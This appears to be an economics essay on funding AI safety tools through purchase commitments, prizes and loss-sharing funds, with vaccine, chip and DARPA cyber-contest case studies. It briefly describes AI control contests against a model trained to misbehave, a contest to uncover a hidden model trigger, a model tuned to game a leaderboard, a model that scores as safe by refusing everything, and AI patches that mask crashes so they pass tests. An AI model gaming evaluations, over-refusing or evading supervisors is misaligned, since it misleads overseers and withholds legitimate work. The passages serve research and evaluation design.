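Snyder and colleagues calculated that, on top of the $1.5 billion, Gavi would spend $6.3 billion if manufacturers supplied the full 200 million doses for ten years. They thought doubts about whether Gavi could pay were perhaps the greatest source of uncertainty about demand. For a software tool, later spending would be lower because another copy costs little to make, but an audit would keep costing money for as long as people carried it out.

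By 2016 the vaccines had reached 60 of the 73 countries, and annual supply exceeded 160 million doses, enough for over 50 million children. Nearly half of the target children in eligible countries had received the full course by 2018, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues report that by early 2020 the vaccines had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

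### What the AMC itself achieved

Those are results of the vaccine, and some of them would have come without the AMC. The older seven-strain vaccine reached its first Gavi country nine years after rich countries introduced it, while the newer vaccines arrived with almost no delay. But other programmes with the same goal started around the same time, and the newer vaccines had far more funding.

Kremer and colleagues prefer to compare pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. In Gavi countries, coverage of pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage of rotavirus vaccine, and shortages were less severe. Kremer and colleagues calculate that if pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have been immunised and over 12 million more years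 of healthy life would have been lost.

This is useful evidence, but it compares only two vaccines. Snyder and colleagues had pointed out years earlier that rotavirus vaccine faced shifting funding priorities and early worries about its safety in developing countries. Kremer and colleagues admit that they "lack a valid counterfactual" and do not know when the pneumococcal vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without the AMC. All three helped to design the programme, so their admission carries some weight.

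They argue that the AMC was worthwhile even if there was only a small chance that it sped up the vaccine, because the vaccine is so cost-effective. At the initial prices, each year of healthy life gained cost $83. Supporters of an AMC for AI safety tools cannot make this argument, because nobody has comparable figures for the harm that an interpretability tool prevents.

The pilot did much less for research. GlaxoSmithKline's and Pfizer's vaccines were nearly finished before the donors made their promise. Only one more vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in the following decade, and its developers also received substantial push funding. The fund may have been too small to attract more, or the science too hard. The working group had chosen pneumococcal disease because its vaccines were nearly finished, so the result is weak evidence against using AMCs for invention. But the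 best-known AMC also offers hardly any evidence that AMCs work for technologies that are still far off, as they would need to for interpretability.

### Whether the donors paid too much

Some activists argued that $3.50 a dose was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should instead be compared with the lowest price at which a company will take part. That can be well above manufacturing cost if the top-up does not cover the cost of the factory, or if the company fears that richer countries will demand a discount once they see the low price.

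They also argue that offering too little does more harm than offering too much. Donors who overpay by $1 lose that dollar, but if they offer too little, the company refuses and children go without the vaccine. By their calculation, $3.50 was a better price than $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that companies would refuse the lower price, though the exact figure depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings. Snyder and colleagues' model gives a similar result. When only the manufacturer knows its costs, raising the long-term price from $3.50 to $3.75 increases the programme's net benefit from $7.5 billion to $8.7 billion.

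The critics still have a point. Both companies carried on after the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have joined for less. But lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose outside the programme, so $3.50 was not excessive by market standards.

The argument for a generous commitment depends on knowing that the product is worth far more than it costs. That seems plausible for a good test of whether a model can help start an epidemic, but a funder would have to judge the test's value without anything like the trial data available for vaccines. The case for overpaying to be safe is weaker when the funder is less sure of that value.

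### Purchases of COVID-19 vaccines

The US government made much larger promises in 2020 through Operation Warp Speed. It agreed, for example, to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses if the company produced a working vaccine. Its orders for COVID-19 vaccines came to $29.2 billion. The first vaccine received emergency authorisation in December 2020, seven months after the programme began.

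These purchases were close to an AMC, but the government negotiated with individual companies instead of making the same offer to any qualifying supplier, and the price changed between orders. They had an advantage over the pneumococcal pilot because the products did not exist when the programme started.

It is hard to say how much the promises added. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines was worldwide, so any company that made one could expect to sell it. Decades of public research had produced the key technologies, including the fatty particles that deliver some of the vaccines into cells, and the government also helped pay for trials and factories. The advance purchases probably made it easier for companies to build factories before they knew their vaccines worked. But the purchases don't show that a promise to buy can, by itself, draw companies into a field with few customers and immature science,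 as is the case for much of interpretability today.

### A proposal for AI safety tools

A 2026 proposal would use advance market commitments for three products that its supporters think don't fit neatly into either research or commerce: interpretability tools that work on large models, systems for independent audits, and secure computing clusters with verified safety properties. Donors would publish a specification and top up the price AI developers paid for products that met it, until the donors had spent an agreed amount. One model for the proposal is Frontier, a group of companies that has promised to buy $925 million of carbon removal by 2030.

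One motive for AMCs is that AI safety may soon have more money than its grantmakers can handle. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and only a few dozen people seriously assess AI safety grants. An AMC lets a funder commit a large sum without judging hundreds of applications, and it is open to people the funder has never met. Experts still have to write the specification and test what suppliers submit, though, and they may be as scarce as grantmakers.

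The three products suit an AMC to different degrees. Secure clusters are most like vaccine factories, because they need expensive capacity that a supplier would hesitate to build without a buyer. Audit systems need some research and a lot of trained labour. The interpretability tool is the furthest from existing, and it is the only one for which the AMC would have to draw investment into early research, which the pneumococcal pilot never tested.

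The small number of buyers is a problem for all three. The vaccine fund spread its payments across hundreds of millions of doses in dozens of countries. Suppose the $50 million subsidy in the investor's example paid $500,000 each time a developer used the tool on a new model. The supplier would need 100 uses to collect the full subsidy, or 20 from each of five developers. If two of the five weren't interested, the other three would each have to use it more than 30 times. Investors would want a guaranteed minimum number of purchases, probably a large one.

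Requiring buyers to contribute may also backfire. A country that pays $0.20 for a dose of vaccine wants the vaccine to work, but a developer that pays for an audit may prefer one that rarely finds anything. The market test that protects donors from funding useless vaccines could therefore steer donors' money to lenient auditors. A funder could avoid this by buying the audits itself and publishing the results, provided that developers gave the auditors access.

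### The UK's promise to buy AI chips

The nearest thing to an AI precedent is a UK government promise to buy chips. In November 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government would act as a "first customer" for British chip companies. His letter, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal and Boost Jobs, Growth* (2025), promised up to £100 million for chips for public supercomputers, subject to due diligence and to the companies first reaching a performance benchmark.

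The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million in June and restricted it to inference chips, which run AI models after training. The government reasoned that young companies struggle to get beyond a prototype without a credible early customer, especially against large established suppliers, and that buyers elsewhere would have more confidence in chips already used in a national system. It planned to spend another £250 million on specialised chips later.

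A note to editors in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* briefly describes the state's intended purchase as hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". A chip can be faster than its rivals but use more electricity, or run one kind of model better and another worse, so a supplier would need much more detail before investing. The tender may have provided it.

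The government planned to award the contracts in the summer of 2026 but announced them on 6 December, in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million. Raconteur had reported in June that the government did not guarantee it would spend the money on British chips. The announcement did not include each company's share or a delivery timetable, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026).

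The first orders came about a year after the promise, and the chips are not yet in service. *Expression of Interest* (2026), from DSIT, the department then in charge, gives early 2028 as the date for switching on the first part of the new supercomputer, including these chips. In July 2026 the department was still looking for an organisation to host the machine.

The scheme is not quite an AMC in the original sense. Kremer and Glennerster's promise was open to any supplier that met the standard and depended on people using the product, whereas the UK chose three suppliers and is buying for its own researchers. How far the scheme counts as pull funding also depends on whether the companies get paid if their chips miss the benchmark.

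The scheme's effect on investment will be hard to isolate too. Fractile raised £165 million in May 2026. In November, before the government announced the contracts, it raised over £500 million at a valuation of more than £5 billion (EconoTimes, *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million*, 2026). Investors had known about the promised purchases for a year by then and may have counted on them. But they may equally have wanted a share in a booming industry, and the state itself invested in the November round (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026).

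The companies also had push funding and practical help. The hardware plan included £120 million for innovation, part of it for a laboratory where companies can test their systems on real AI workloads. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) reports a further £9.8 million for a supercomputer at Durham University on which companies can demonstrate their hardware to customers. An AMC for AI safety tools would need similar support, because a supplier cannot prove that an auditing tool works on advanced models without access to them.

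Chips were a comparatively easy choice for a purchase promise. The government wanted them for its own use, engineers have standard ways to measure their speed, and a successful supplier can sell to data centres worldwide. For hardware security, which is closer to an AI safety tool, the same plan relied on push funding through an £18 million research programme. That programme will now pay for a laboratory to help British companies make hardware that is harder to attack.

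## The case for prizes

An advance market commitment (AMC) works badly where there are hardly any customers, but an inducement prize pays the winner even if nobody buys the result. That could make prizes useful for interpretability tools. The drawback is that a tool can win without any customer confirming that it is worth having.

### When a prize suits the problem

Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that a prize, like other pull funding, suits a funder that knows what it wants but not who can supply it. The result also has to be easier to check than to produce. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict how its customers would rate films, and it could check any entry against ratings it had kept back. A group formed from three rival teams won about three years later. In policy research, by contrast, deciding whether an idea is good can be harder than having it.

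Prizes also bring publicity, and people may work harder for a famous award than the money alone would justify. Delaney therefore wants prizes for problems that are fun to work on, with endorsements from well-known people. But publicity is a disadvantage in sensitive areas. For example, thieves could learn as much as defenders from a public contest to steal model weights.

### What a race costs

Suppose a funder offers a $10 million prize, each team has to spend $1 million to compete, all teams have an equal chance, and one of them is sure to win. With n teams, each expects to gain (10/n − 1) million dollars, which is positive with fewer than ten teams and zero with ten. Up to ten teams will therefore enter, and ten teams would spend $10 million between them. If any one of them could have done the job alone, $9 million of that would go to duplicated work.

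Duplicated work is less wasteful when teams may fail. Now suppose each team has an independent 25% chance of success, and the first to succeed wins the prize.

| Teams in the race | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance added by the last team | Each team's expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25 points | $2.5 million |
| 3 | 58% | 14 points | $1.9 million |
| 6 | 82% | 6 points | $1.4 million |
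| 9 | 92% | 2.5 points | $1.03 million |
| 10 | 94% | 1.9 points | $0.94 million |

Nine teams enter, because a tenth would expect to win less than the $1 million it would spend. If the tool is worth $20 million to society, an extra team justifies its cost only if it raises the chance of success by at least five percentage points. Only the first six teams do, so three of the nine are surplus. But if the tool is worth $100 million, even a twelfth team would justify its cost, so the prize is too small.

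The funder has little reason to worry about surplus teams, since the teams spend their own money. In AI safety, the main loss is likely to be skilled people's time, because engineers who lose a race could have been building a different tool. Prizes also discourage openness, because a team that publishes a useful program or a failed approach saves its rivals time.

### Partial prizes and money up front

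Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results, provided the winners share what they found. Netflix gave yearly awards of $50,000 for progress and required the winners to publish their methods. Teams that have fallen behind can then start from the leader's position. The leader loses its advantage, though, so a partial prize has to be large enough to compensate.

Teams also need money up front. In the ten-team race, each contestant has a 90% chance of losing $1 million. A large company can take that risk, but a start-up whose entire capital is $1 million probably can't, even if it has the best idea. The funder could pay half of every team's costs, but each team would then risk only $500,000, and the race would attract up to twenty teams instead of ten. To avoid this, the funder would have to limit how many teams it supports, which means picking promising applicants, a task the prize was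 supposed to make unnecessary.

### What older prizes achieved

The best historical evidence for prizes comes from English farming. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studies the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held every year between 1839 and 1939. Prizes attracted many more entries, and the quality of patents in the same fields rose. The effect on patents was especially clear when the society chose prize categories by strict rotation, which suggests that the effect did not arise simply because the society gave prizes in fields that were already advancing. Brunt and colleagues also found that the increase did not come from inventors switching fields, and that medals mattered more than money.

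Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, is much more skeptical of prizes. She argues that many of the famous stories about them, including the one about the British government's reward for measuring longitude at sea, are inaccurate or misleading. She draws instead on broader samples from Britain, France and the United States, which cover celebrated and ordinary inventors as well as awards at industrial exhibitions. In her account, committees that gave out rewards did worse than the market in several ways, and some of their faults may be inherent in rewards set without reference to what buyers want. For instance, the Royal Society of Arts long refused to consider patented inventions, which gave anyone with a commercially valuable idea a reason to stay away.

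Brunt and colleagues show that a well-run prize can draw inventors into a chosen field. This is compatible with Khan's concern about whether committees reward the inventions that matter most. Farm machinery was also well suited to prizes, because judges could watch a machine at work and a medal helped its maker sell it to farmers. An interpretability tool has far fewer potential buyers, so a prize for one would probably have to offer more money.

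### A European scheme for safety milestones

In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse and Valet (2024), economists at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, propose that the EU award prizes for reaching a series of safety milestones. The first developer whose model reached a milestone would receive a reward fixed in advance, and the others could still compete for the next one. Companies and universities could use any method they liked. The EU might require the models to be open source so that everyone could copy the safety techniques. The money would go to developers of safer models, so it would support separate evaluation or interpretability tools only if developers needed them to win.

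Rehse and Valet take inspiration from scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Investors put billions of dollars into AI partly because that progress was predictable. Rehse and Valet hope that milestones would lead developers to a similarly predictable way of increasing safety, if there is one.

Each milestone would cover usefulness as well as safety, because a model could score well on safety by refusing to answer anything. To measure safety, some people would try to make the model misbehave in a chosen way, such as inventing facts when asked for accurate ones, and others would judge whether they had succeeded. To measure usefulness, members of the public would compare answers from two unnamed models, as they do on the website Chatbot Arena. Rehse and Valet expect both tests to be hard to game, but that seems optimistic for Chatbot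 Arena, where Meta in 2025 entered a version of its Llama 4 model that it had tuned to please voters.

The EU would also have to decide how much to pay. It wants the smallest reward that brings in enough serious competitors, but only the developers know what that is, and they have every reason to exaggerate. The proposed solution is a survey method called choice-matching:

1. The EU announces that it intends to commit substantial funding, and developers who want to compete register in advance.
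2. It asks a random sample of them for the smallest reward that would make them try to reach the milestone first.
3. It also asks what they would pay for something they all need, such as the chips used to train AI models.
4. Each developer then has to buy chips at the price named by another developer that gave a similar answer about the reward.

The method assumes that developers with more expensive plans need larger rewards and also value chips more highly. Suppose (with invented figures) that a developer would compete for €20 million and values a chip at €30,000. If it asks for €40 million, the EU matches it with a developer that does need €40 million and values a chip at €45,000. The first developer must then pay €45,000 for each chip, which is €15,000 more than the chip is worth to it.

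The penalty has to be large enough to discourage developers from asking for too much. At €15,000 a chip, a developer would have to buy more than 1,300 chips to lose as much as the extra €20 million it asked for, though its answer is only one of many and it may not win. The method also seems to protect less well against answers that are too low. A developer that asked for too little would get cheap chips, and its only loss would be a smaller prize. Rehse and Valet mention that developers might misunderstand the survey or collude to raise the reward.

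If five developers ask for €10 million, €15 million, €20 million, €40 million and €80 million, a reward of €20 million should attract three of them and €40 million should attract four. The EU would choose the amount according to its budget and pay more if in doubt. But the amounts developers ask for will partly depend on their guesses about the competition. If each developer spends €5 million and has an equal chance of winning, it needs a prize of €10 million to break even against one rival and €25 million against four.

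### Proposals for prizes in 2026

Delaney considers which fields of AI safety suit prizes. He is most hopeful about verifying how people use AI chips, because engineers can describe in detail what they need. One example is a device that data centres could install so that their chips can run AI models but not train them. A funder could offer a prize for a prototype that met targets for cost and quality, or use an AMC to buy a set number of devices.

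Contests might also work for AI control, which means getting useful work from a model its developer doesn't trust. Contestants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches harmful actions by a stronger model trained to misbehave. To win, the supervisor would have to be reliable enough within a limit on computing power.

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have already run a small interpretability contest, offering $50,000 to people who could work out the trigger they had hidden in a model. The organisers could check answers easily because they had planted the trigger themselves. Delaney warns, though, that interpretability researchers change direction quickly, so a prize for a particular approach could be out of date within a year.

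He doubts that anyone can write a detailed specification for solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A funder could instead rely on judges, offering billions of dollars payable only once a varied panel of safety researchers agreed that the problem was solved. But he expects progress to come in small steps, which a single final prize would not reward. One response to his post proposes judging each of ten years repeatedly, without setting a goal. Once a year for the decade after each of those years, a jury would give $10 million to whoever had most helped things go well in that year. This would cost $1 billion in total, and contestants would have to guess what juries up to a decade later would value.

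Delaney also thinks prizes suit donors who hold shares in AI companies. If their investments double before a prize falls due, they can pay for a $10 million prize with $5 million of today's money. This saves them money only if the contestants can't get similar returns. A contestant who could double money over the same period would also value the prize at $5 million today, and would put in only as much work as that amount justifies. A stronger argument is that independent judges and clear rules would make it easier for researchers to accept money from AI company staff without seeming to depend on them.

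Another 2026 proposal calls for prizes worth billions of dollars, large enough for investors to fund contestants in return for equity. Investors, not philanthropists, would choose the teams. Suppose five teams spend $1 million each to compete for $10 million, and an investor backs all five for 60% of their winnings. The investor pays $5 million and receives $6 million whichever team wins. Owning part of every team also gives the investor a reason to let them share their work, which would reduce duplication.

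However, a gain of 20% is too little if the contest takes three years. To earn 20% a year, the investor needs $8.64 million back, which requires a prize of $14.4 million, or more if all five teams might fail. Venture investors would also be more interested in a contest whose winner had something to sell afterwards.

The same proposal would spend the first few million dollars on choosing goals. Small prizes would bring in ideas, and experts would then value the best ones, perhaps by dividing an imaginary budget among them. One candidate goal is a low-cost security measure that cuts the risk of model theft by a set percentage, as judged by independent forecasters. Contestants would be working to persuade the forecasters, which is not quite the same as preventing theft, but past contests have broken down over vaguer criteria than this.

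### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The closest completed test of these ideas is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Contestants had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final.

| When | What DARPA paid | To whom | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
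| March 2024 | $1 million each | Seven small companies chosen from written proposals | 24% |
| August 2024 | $2 million each | The seven best teams in the semifinal | 47% |
| August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | The top three teams in the final | 29% |

Less than a third of the $29.5 million therefore depended on the final round. DARPA (2023) described the early payments as a way to enable small businesses to compete. The challenge mixed push and pull funding, much as Delaney recommends, so it doesn't show how many teams would have entered for the final prizes alone.

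In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of the final. Several of them had competed in the contest or helped to run it, which gave them unusual access but also a stake in its reputation. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours, and each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for using AI models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs, so they knew what there was to find. A patch earned three to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned one or two. Points fell by up to half as time passed.

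Teams also lost points for inaccurate work. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori, a security company, would have come second without this penalty. It came third and won $1.5 million less.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The contest was not the only reason for the improvement. The finalists relied mainly on AI models released since the semifinal, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. The organisers had also dropped a rule that disadvantaged systems that were good at patching flaws but poor at finding them.

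DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the rewards companies pay for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a task could be much smaller than a repair, because Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, counts as a task any successful patch, proof, judgement of a report or grouping of related results. He puts total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000, which comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That figure includes several teams' work on the same flaws, but not the prizes or two years of engineers' time.

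The planted flaws were not especially difficult. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with fuzzing, a standard method that feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33. A system that applied such ordinary methods reliably could have finished in the top three. Most of the difference in scores came from systems breaking down. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may be why the systems that came second and third stopped making progress partway through. Still, six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, mainly thanks to language models.

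The finalists also found genuine flaws, which suggests that tools built to find planted flaws can find real ones. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste reports that independent engineers reproduced 27 problems, although some didn't count as security flaws under the projects' own rules. An interpretability contest would be harder to check in this way, because organisers can plant a hidden motive in a model, but nobody has a confirmed list of the hidden motives that arise by accident.

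Automatic tests were not enough to check the patches. When Zhang and colleagues had experts review patches from Claude Code and a simpler tool, 38% and 46% of those that had passed every automatic test were wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The systems that came first and second in the contest did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a later review of 630 AI-written patches with similar results. A prize that relied only on automatic tests would have paid for many of these faulty patches.

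### What the contestants did next

All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, and DARPA and its health counterpart added $1.4 million for teams that applied the technology to important software. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than six months later, hardly anyone outside the original teams could run the published systems. The teams had designed them for cloud computers that the organisers had since shut down, and the winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 of those machines.

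Their study of the code also found duplicated work, as the economics of a race would predict. Every team had written its own software to track its spending on AI models and to test patches. Combining one team's method of finding flaws with another's method of fixing them required rebuilding part of a system. Chin and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, have since built a shared framework to solve this. They moved Atlantis onto it and found ten new flaws in eight projects. By May 2026 the team had used the framework to find 25 flaws in 16 programs, and maintainers had fixed nine, according to Woeste.

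A funder could have set a rule at the start that part of the prize would be paid only after outsiders had run the system on ordinary computers. It might also have paid one group to write the software all the teams needed. Either change would have made the contest slower to organise but given the teams more time for the parts where their ideas differed.

The contest offers little evidence on whether investors would fund contestants. The first-place team combined Samsung's research division with three universities, and several other teams came from universities or existing security companies, which could draw on their own staff. The three winning teams told CyberScoop that they would put most of the prize money into further development or look for ways to sell the technology.

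Theori has gone furthest commercially. In December 2025 it presented Xint Code, which *Announcing Xint Code* (2025) describes as building on the company's success in the contest. The tool had already found serious, previously unknown flaws in three widely used databases. Theori began selling it in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Theori launches Xint Code AI platform to uncover hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). OpenAI launched Codex Security the same month without having competed for a prize, so Theori's product, or something like it, might well have reached customers without the prize.

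## The case for sharing investors' losses: guarantees and blended finance

Prizes and advance market commitments (AMCs) pay only for success, so an investor who backs a failed tool can still lose everything. Guarantees and blended finance reduce that loss. Supporters propose them for companies that could earn modest returns from AI safety tools, but not enough to make up for the risk. If a funder agrees to take the first losses, a small sum can attract a much larger one from investors, and the funder may recover its money and reuse it.

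### What a small cushion can do

Suppose a foundation puts $20 million of first-loss capital into a $100 million fund, and private investors put in the other $80 million. If the fund loses 30% of its value, the foundation loses its whole $20 million and the private investors lose $10 million, which is 12.5% of their money instead of the 30% they would have lost without this protection.

Suppose the fund has a one-in-four chance of that loss and otherwise grows by 20%. Investors who shared equally in gains and losses would make 7.5% on average, a low return for the risk. If the foundation takes the first losses and asks only for its money back when the fund grows, the private investors gain 25% if it grows and lose 12.5% if it doesn't. Their average gain rises to almost 16%. The foundation loses $5 million on average, and $80 million of private money goes into safety companies.

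The foundation would get nothing back from a $20 million grant, but here it recovers $15 million on average and can put that into another fund. If it kept reinvesting at these odds, its original $20 million would eventually supply a total of $80 million in first-loss capital. But funds of this kind often last ten years, so even the third round would start two decades from now.

A guarantee also lets the funder keep its money invested elsewhere until a loss occurs, but investors have to trust that the money will still be there. That could be a problem for donors whose wealth is in AI company shares, because a slump in AI could ruin the safety start-ups and shrink the donors' fortunes at the same time.

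### How large the cushion has to be

A funder that wants its money to go far will offer as small a cushion as it can. Ben Slimane, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework For Structuring a Blended Finance Fund*, point out that private investors bear more risk as the amount of private money per dollar of cushion goes up. One way to settle the size is to choose a cushion J for which

Pr(losses > J) < ε

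where ε is the largest chance of losing money that the private investors will accept.

Suppose a $100 million fund makes 20 loans of $5 million each. Each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, and a default costs the fund half the loan, so the expected loss is 10% × 50%, or 5% of the fund. If the defaults are independent, a $15 million cushion leaves private investors with less than a 1% chance of losing anything, ignoring interest.

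AI safety companies are unlikely to fail independently, because many of them would sell to the same few developers. Suppose there is a one-in-20 chance that these developers stop buying from outsiders. Each borrower's chance of defaulting is 60% if they stop and about 7.4% if they don't, which keeps the average at 10%. The expected loss is still 5%, but the cushion now has to be $35 million. The OECD's *Navigating Concessionality in Structured Funds to De-risk Private Finance* (2026) reports that correlation between defaults was also the main influence on the size of the cushion in simulations by Amundi, the asset manager where Ben Slimane and colleagues work.

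A fund could spread its risk by also lending to companies that protect banks' or hospitals' AI agents. Those companies have many more customers, but they need the help less.

### Raising gains instead

A funder can also increase investors' gains rather than share their losses. Suppose public investors put $40 million into a fund and private investors put in $60 million, with the right to buy out the public stake at cost. If the fund returns $200 million, sharing in proportion would give the private investors $120 million. If they buy out the public stake instead, they pay the public investors $40 million and keep $160 million. Israel offered venture capital funds this kind of option in the 1990s.

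The table compares this option with the $20 million cushion, assuming that the foundation providing the cushion takes its proportional share of any profit.

| The $100 million fund returns | Private investors' money back per dollar, on equal terms | With the first-loss cushion | With the option to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $0.30 | $0.38 | $0.30 |
| $70 million | $0.70 | $0.88 | $0.70 |
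| $100 million | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $200 million | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.67 |
| $300 million | $3.00 | $3.00 | $4.33 |

The difference matters in venture investing, where a few winners produce most of the return. Imagine a fund that puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups. Six fail, three break even, and one returns $170 million, so the fund gets back $200 million. If that one had failed too, the fund would have got back only $30 million. A 20% cushion does little for investors who have lost 70% of their money. It also does nothing if they find the winner, whereas the option raises their reward for finding it by a third.

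The option also costs more than the cushion. If the fund is equally likely to return $200 million or $30 million, the public investors give up an average of $20 million compared with equal terms, while the foundation providing the cushion gives up $3 million. But the public investors give up money only when the fund does well, and even then they get their $40 million back.

The option encourages investors to look for very large winners, which is a problem for AI safety. A company that tests models for perhaps five developers is unlikely to return 17 times what its investors paid. An investor with the option would be more interested in a company like Zenity, an agent-monitoring firm that has already raised plenty of money. The cushion suits a company with modest prospects better, provided its chance of failure is also modest.

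### The Global Health Investment Fund

The closest real example is the Global Health Investment Fund (GHIF), which the Gates Foundation and J.P. Morgan launched in 2012 to finance drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests for diseases that mainly affect poorer countries. *GHIF* (Casanova, 2017), a case study for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), describes how the fund worked. The IFC, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, was an investor in the fund.

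The Global Health Investment Fund (GHIF) raised $108 million. The Gates Foundation and the Swedish development agency, Sida, promised to cover all losses up to 20% of the capital invested and half of any losses beyond that. For every $100 million invested, investors would have lost nothing if the fund lost $10 million, $20 million if it lost $60 million, and $40 million if it lost everything. Across the whole fund, the guarantors could have owed up to about $65 million. Sida (2015) reports that the agency guaranteed SEK 75 million in a deal worth about SEK 700 million, so the Gates Foundation carried most of the guarantors' risk.

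Even so, the fund took up to two years to raise its money, and protection against losses was not enough to persuade investors. According to ImpactAlpha's *After a dozen deals, Global Health Investment Fund has overcome a rocky start*, the first version capped their return at 2% a year for ten years. Investors objected that they were still risking some of their capital and should share in any success. The fund changed its terms to give them 80% of any returns above the 2%. *This fund seeks a traditional return and grantlike impact for global health R&D* (Cheney, 2017) reports that J.P. Morgan's chief executive said the aim was a return of 5 to 7%.

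The guarantee did change at least one investor's decision. IFC does not usually invest in new ventures or take the risk that a product fails in development, and Casanova writes that it accepted GHIF's terms because of the protection. But IFC is a public institution, and the other investors included the German government, Grand Challenges Canada and a children's charity, as well as companies such as AXA, Merck and GlaxoSmithKline. So only part of the $108 million was the ordinary commercial money that supporters of blended finance hope to attract.

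GHIF looked for products that had passed early trials and needed money for large final trials or manufacturing. One of its first investments, in 2014, was in EuBiologics, a South Korean maker of cholera vaccine that later supplied Haiti after a hurricane in 2016. It also invested in simpler HIV and malaria tests, and led a $10 million round for a device that stops bleeding after childbirth. Every company had to accept binding terms on access, which usually limited its prices in poorer countries. EuBiologics agreed to lower the price of its vaccine to $1 a dose or less, when the usual price had been $1.85.

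A fund for AI safety tools could set similar conditions. It might require an evaluator to publish its results, or an interpretability company to let independent auditors use its software cheaply. These conditions would benefit the public in ways that a purely commercial investor would have no reason to ask for. They would also reduce profits, which is part of the reason for covering some of investors' losses.

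The financial results appear to have been good. Grand Challenges Canada's *Investment funds* claims that GHIF doubled its money, though its figures show a return of 2.6 times, with $255 million back from $98 million invested. Over ten years that would be about 10% a year before fees, well above the target. Global Health Investment Corporation (2026), the non-profit behind the fund, describes the return as "top quartile" without giving a number, and counts 16 approved products. Both organisations have an interest in making the fund look successful. If their accounts are right, the guarantors owed nothing, because they had promised to cover losses only on the fund as a whole.

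GHIF arguably got private companies to invest in neglected diseases at almost no cost to the guarantors. The fund more than doubled its money, so it may not have needed a guarantee. But investors did not know in 2012 how well it would do, and a guarantee is most useful when investors overestimate a project's risk. Sida says the investments would not have happened without the guarantee, but it has no comparison fund to prove this.

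Other public money helped produce the returns. In 2015 GHIF committed $10 million to moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness whose development had stalled because patients could not pay for it. When US regulators approved the drug, its developer received a priority review voucher, which entitles the holder to a faster decision on another drug. The developer sold the voucher to the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and GHIF made a profit, according to ImpactAlpha's *Global Health Investment Fund clears a profit on voucher sale*. The developer had expected the sale to raise about $40 million, three times the $13 million needed for the last stage of development. The developer's head, Mark Sullivan, said the drug would have stayed "on the shelf" without the voucher scheme.

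The cholera vaccine also had an established buyer in UNICEF, which buys it for countries that need it. GHIF therefore combined loss protection with other schemes that gave its companies something like a customer. A company with a working test for dangerous AI behaviour but nobody to sell it to would need a buyer, perhaps through an AMC, as well as loss protection for its investors.

### What exists near AI safety

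As of December 2026, no first-loss or guaranteed fund for AI safety companies appears to exist, though a foundation could have arranged one privately. Several other kinds of funding are similar.

Specialist venture funds invest in safety start-ups at their own risk. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, runs one, the Safe AI Fund (SAIF). In *Accelerating Safely*, he calls it a "small, focused effort" and offers founders weekly meetings and help with raising money and finding customers. According to *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, an entry on the Effective Altruism website, each company gets $100,000. The money converts into shares at a later funding round, with the valuation capped at $10 million, giving SAIF roughly 1% of the company or more. The $100,000 may help two founders build a prototype, but it would pay for only a small part of the $20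 million interpretability tool in the earlier example. Maginative's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* reports that Ralston would not disclose the fund's size or backers.

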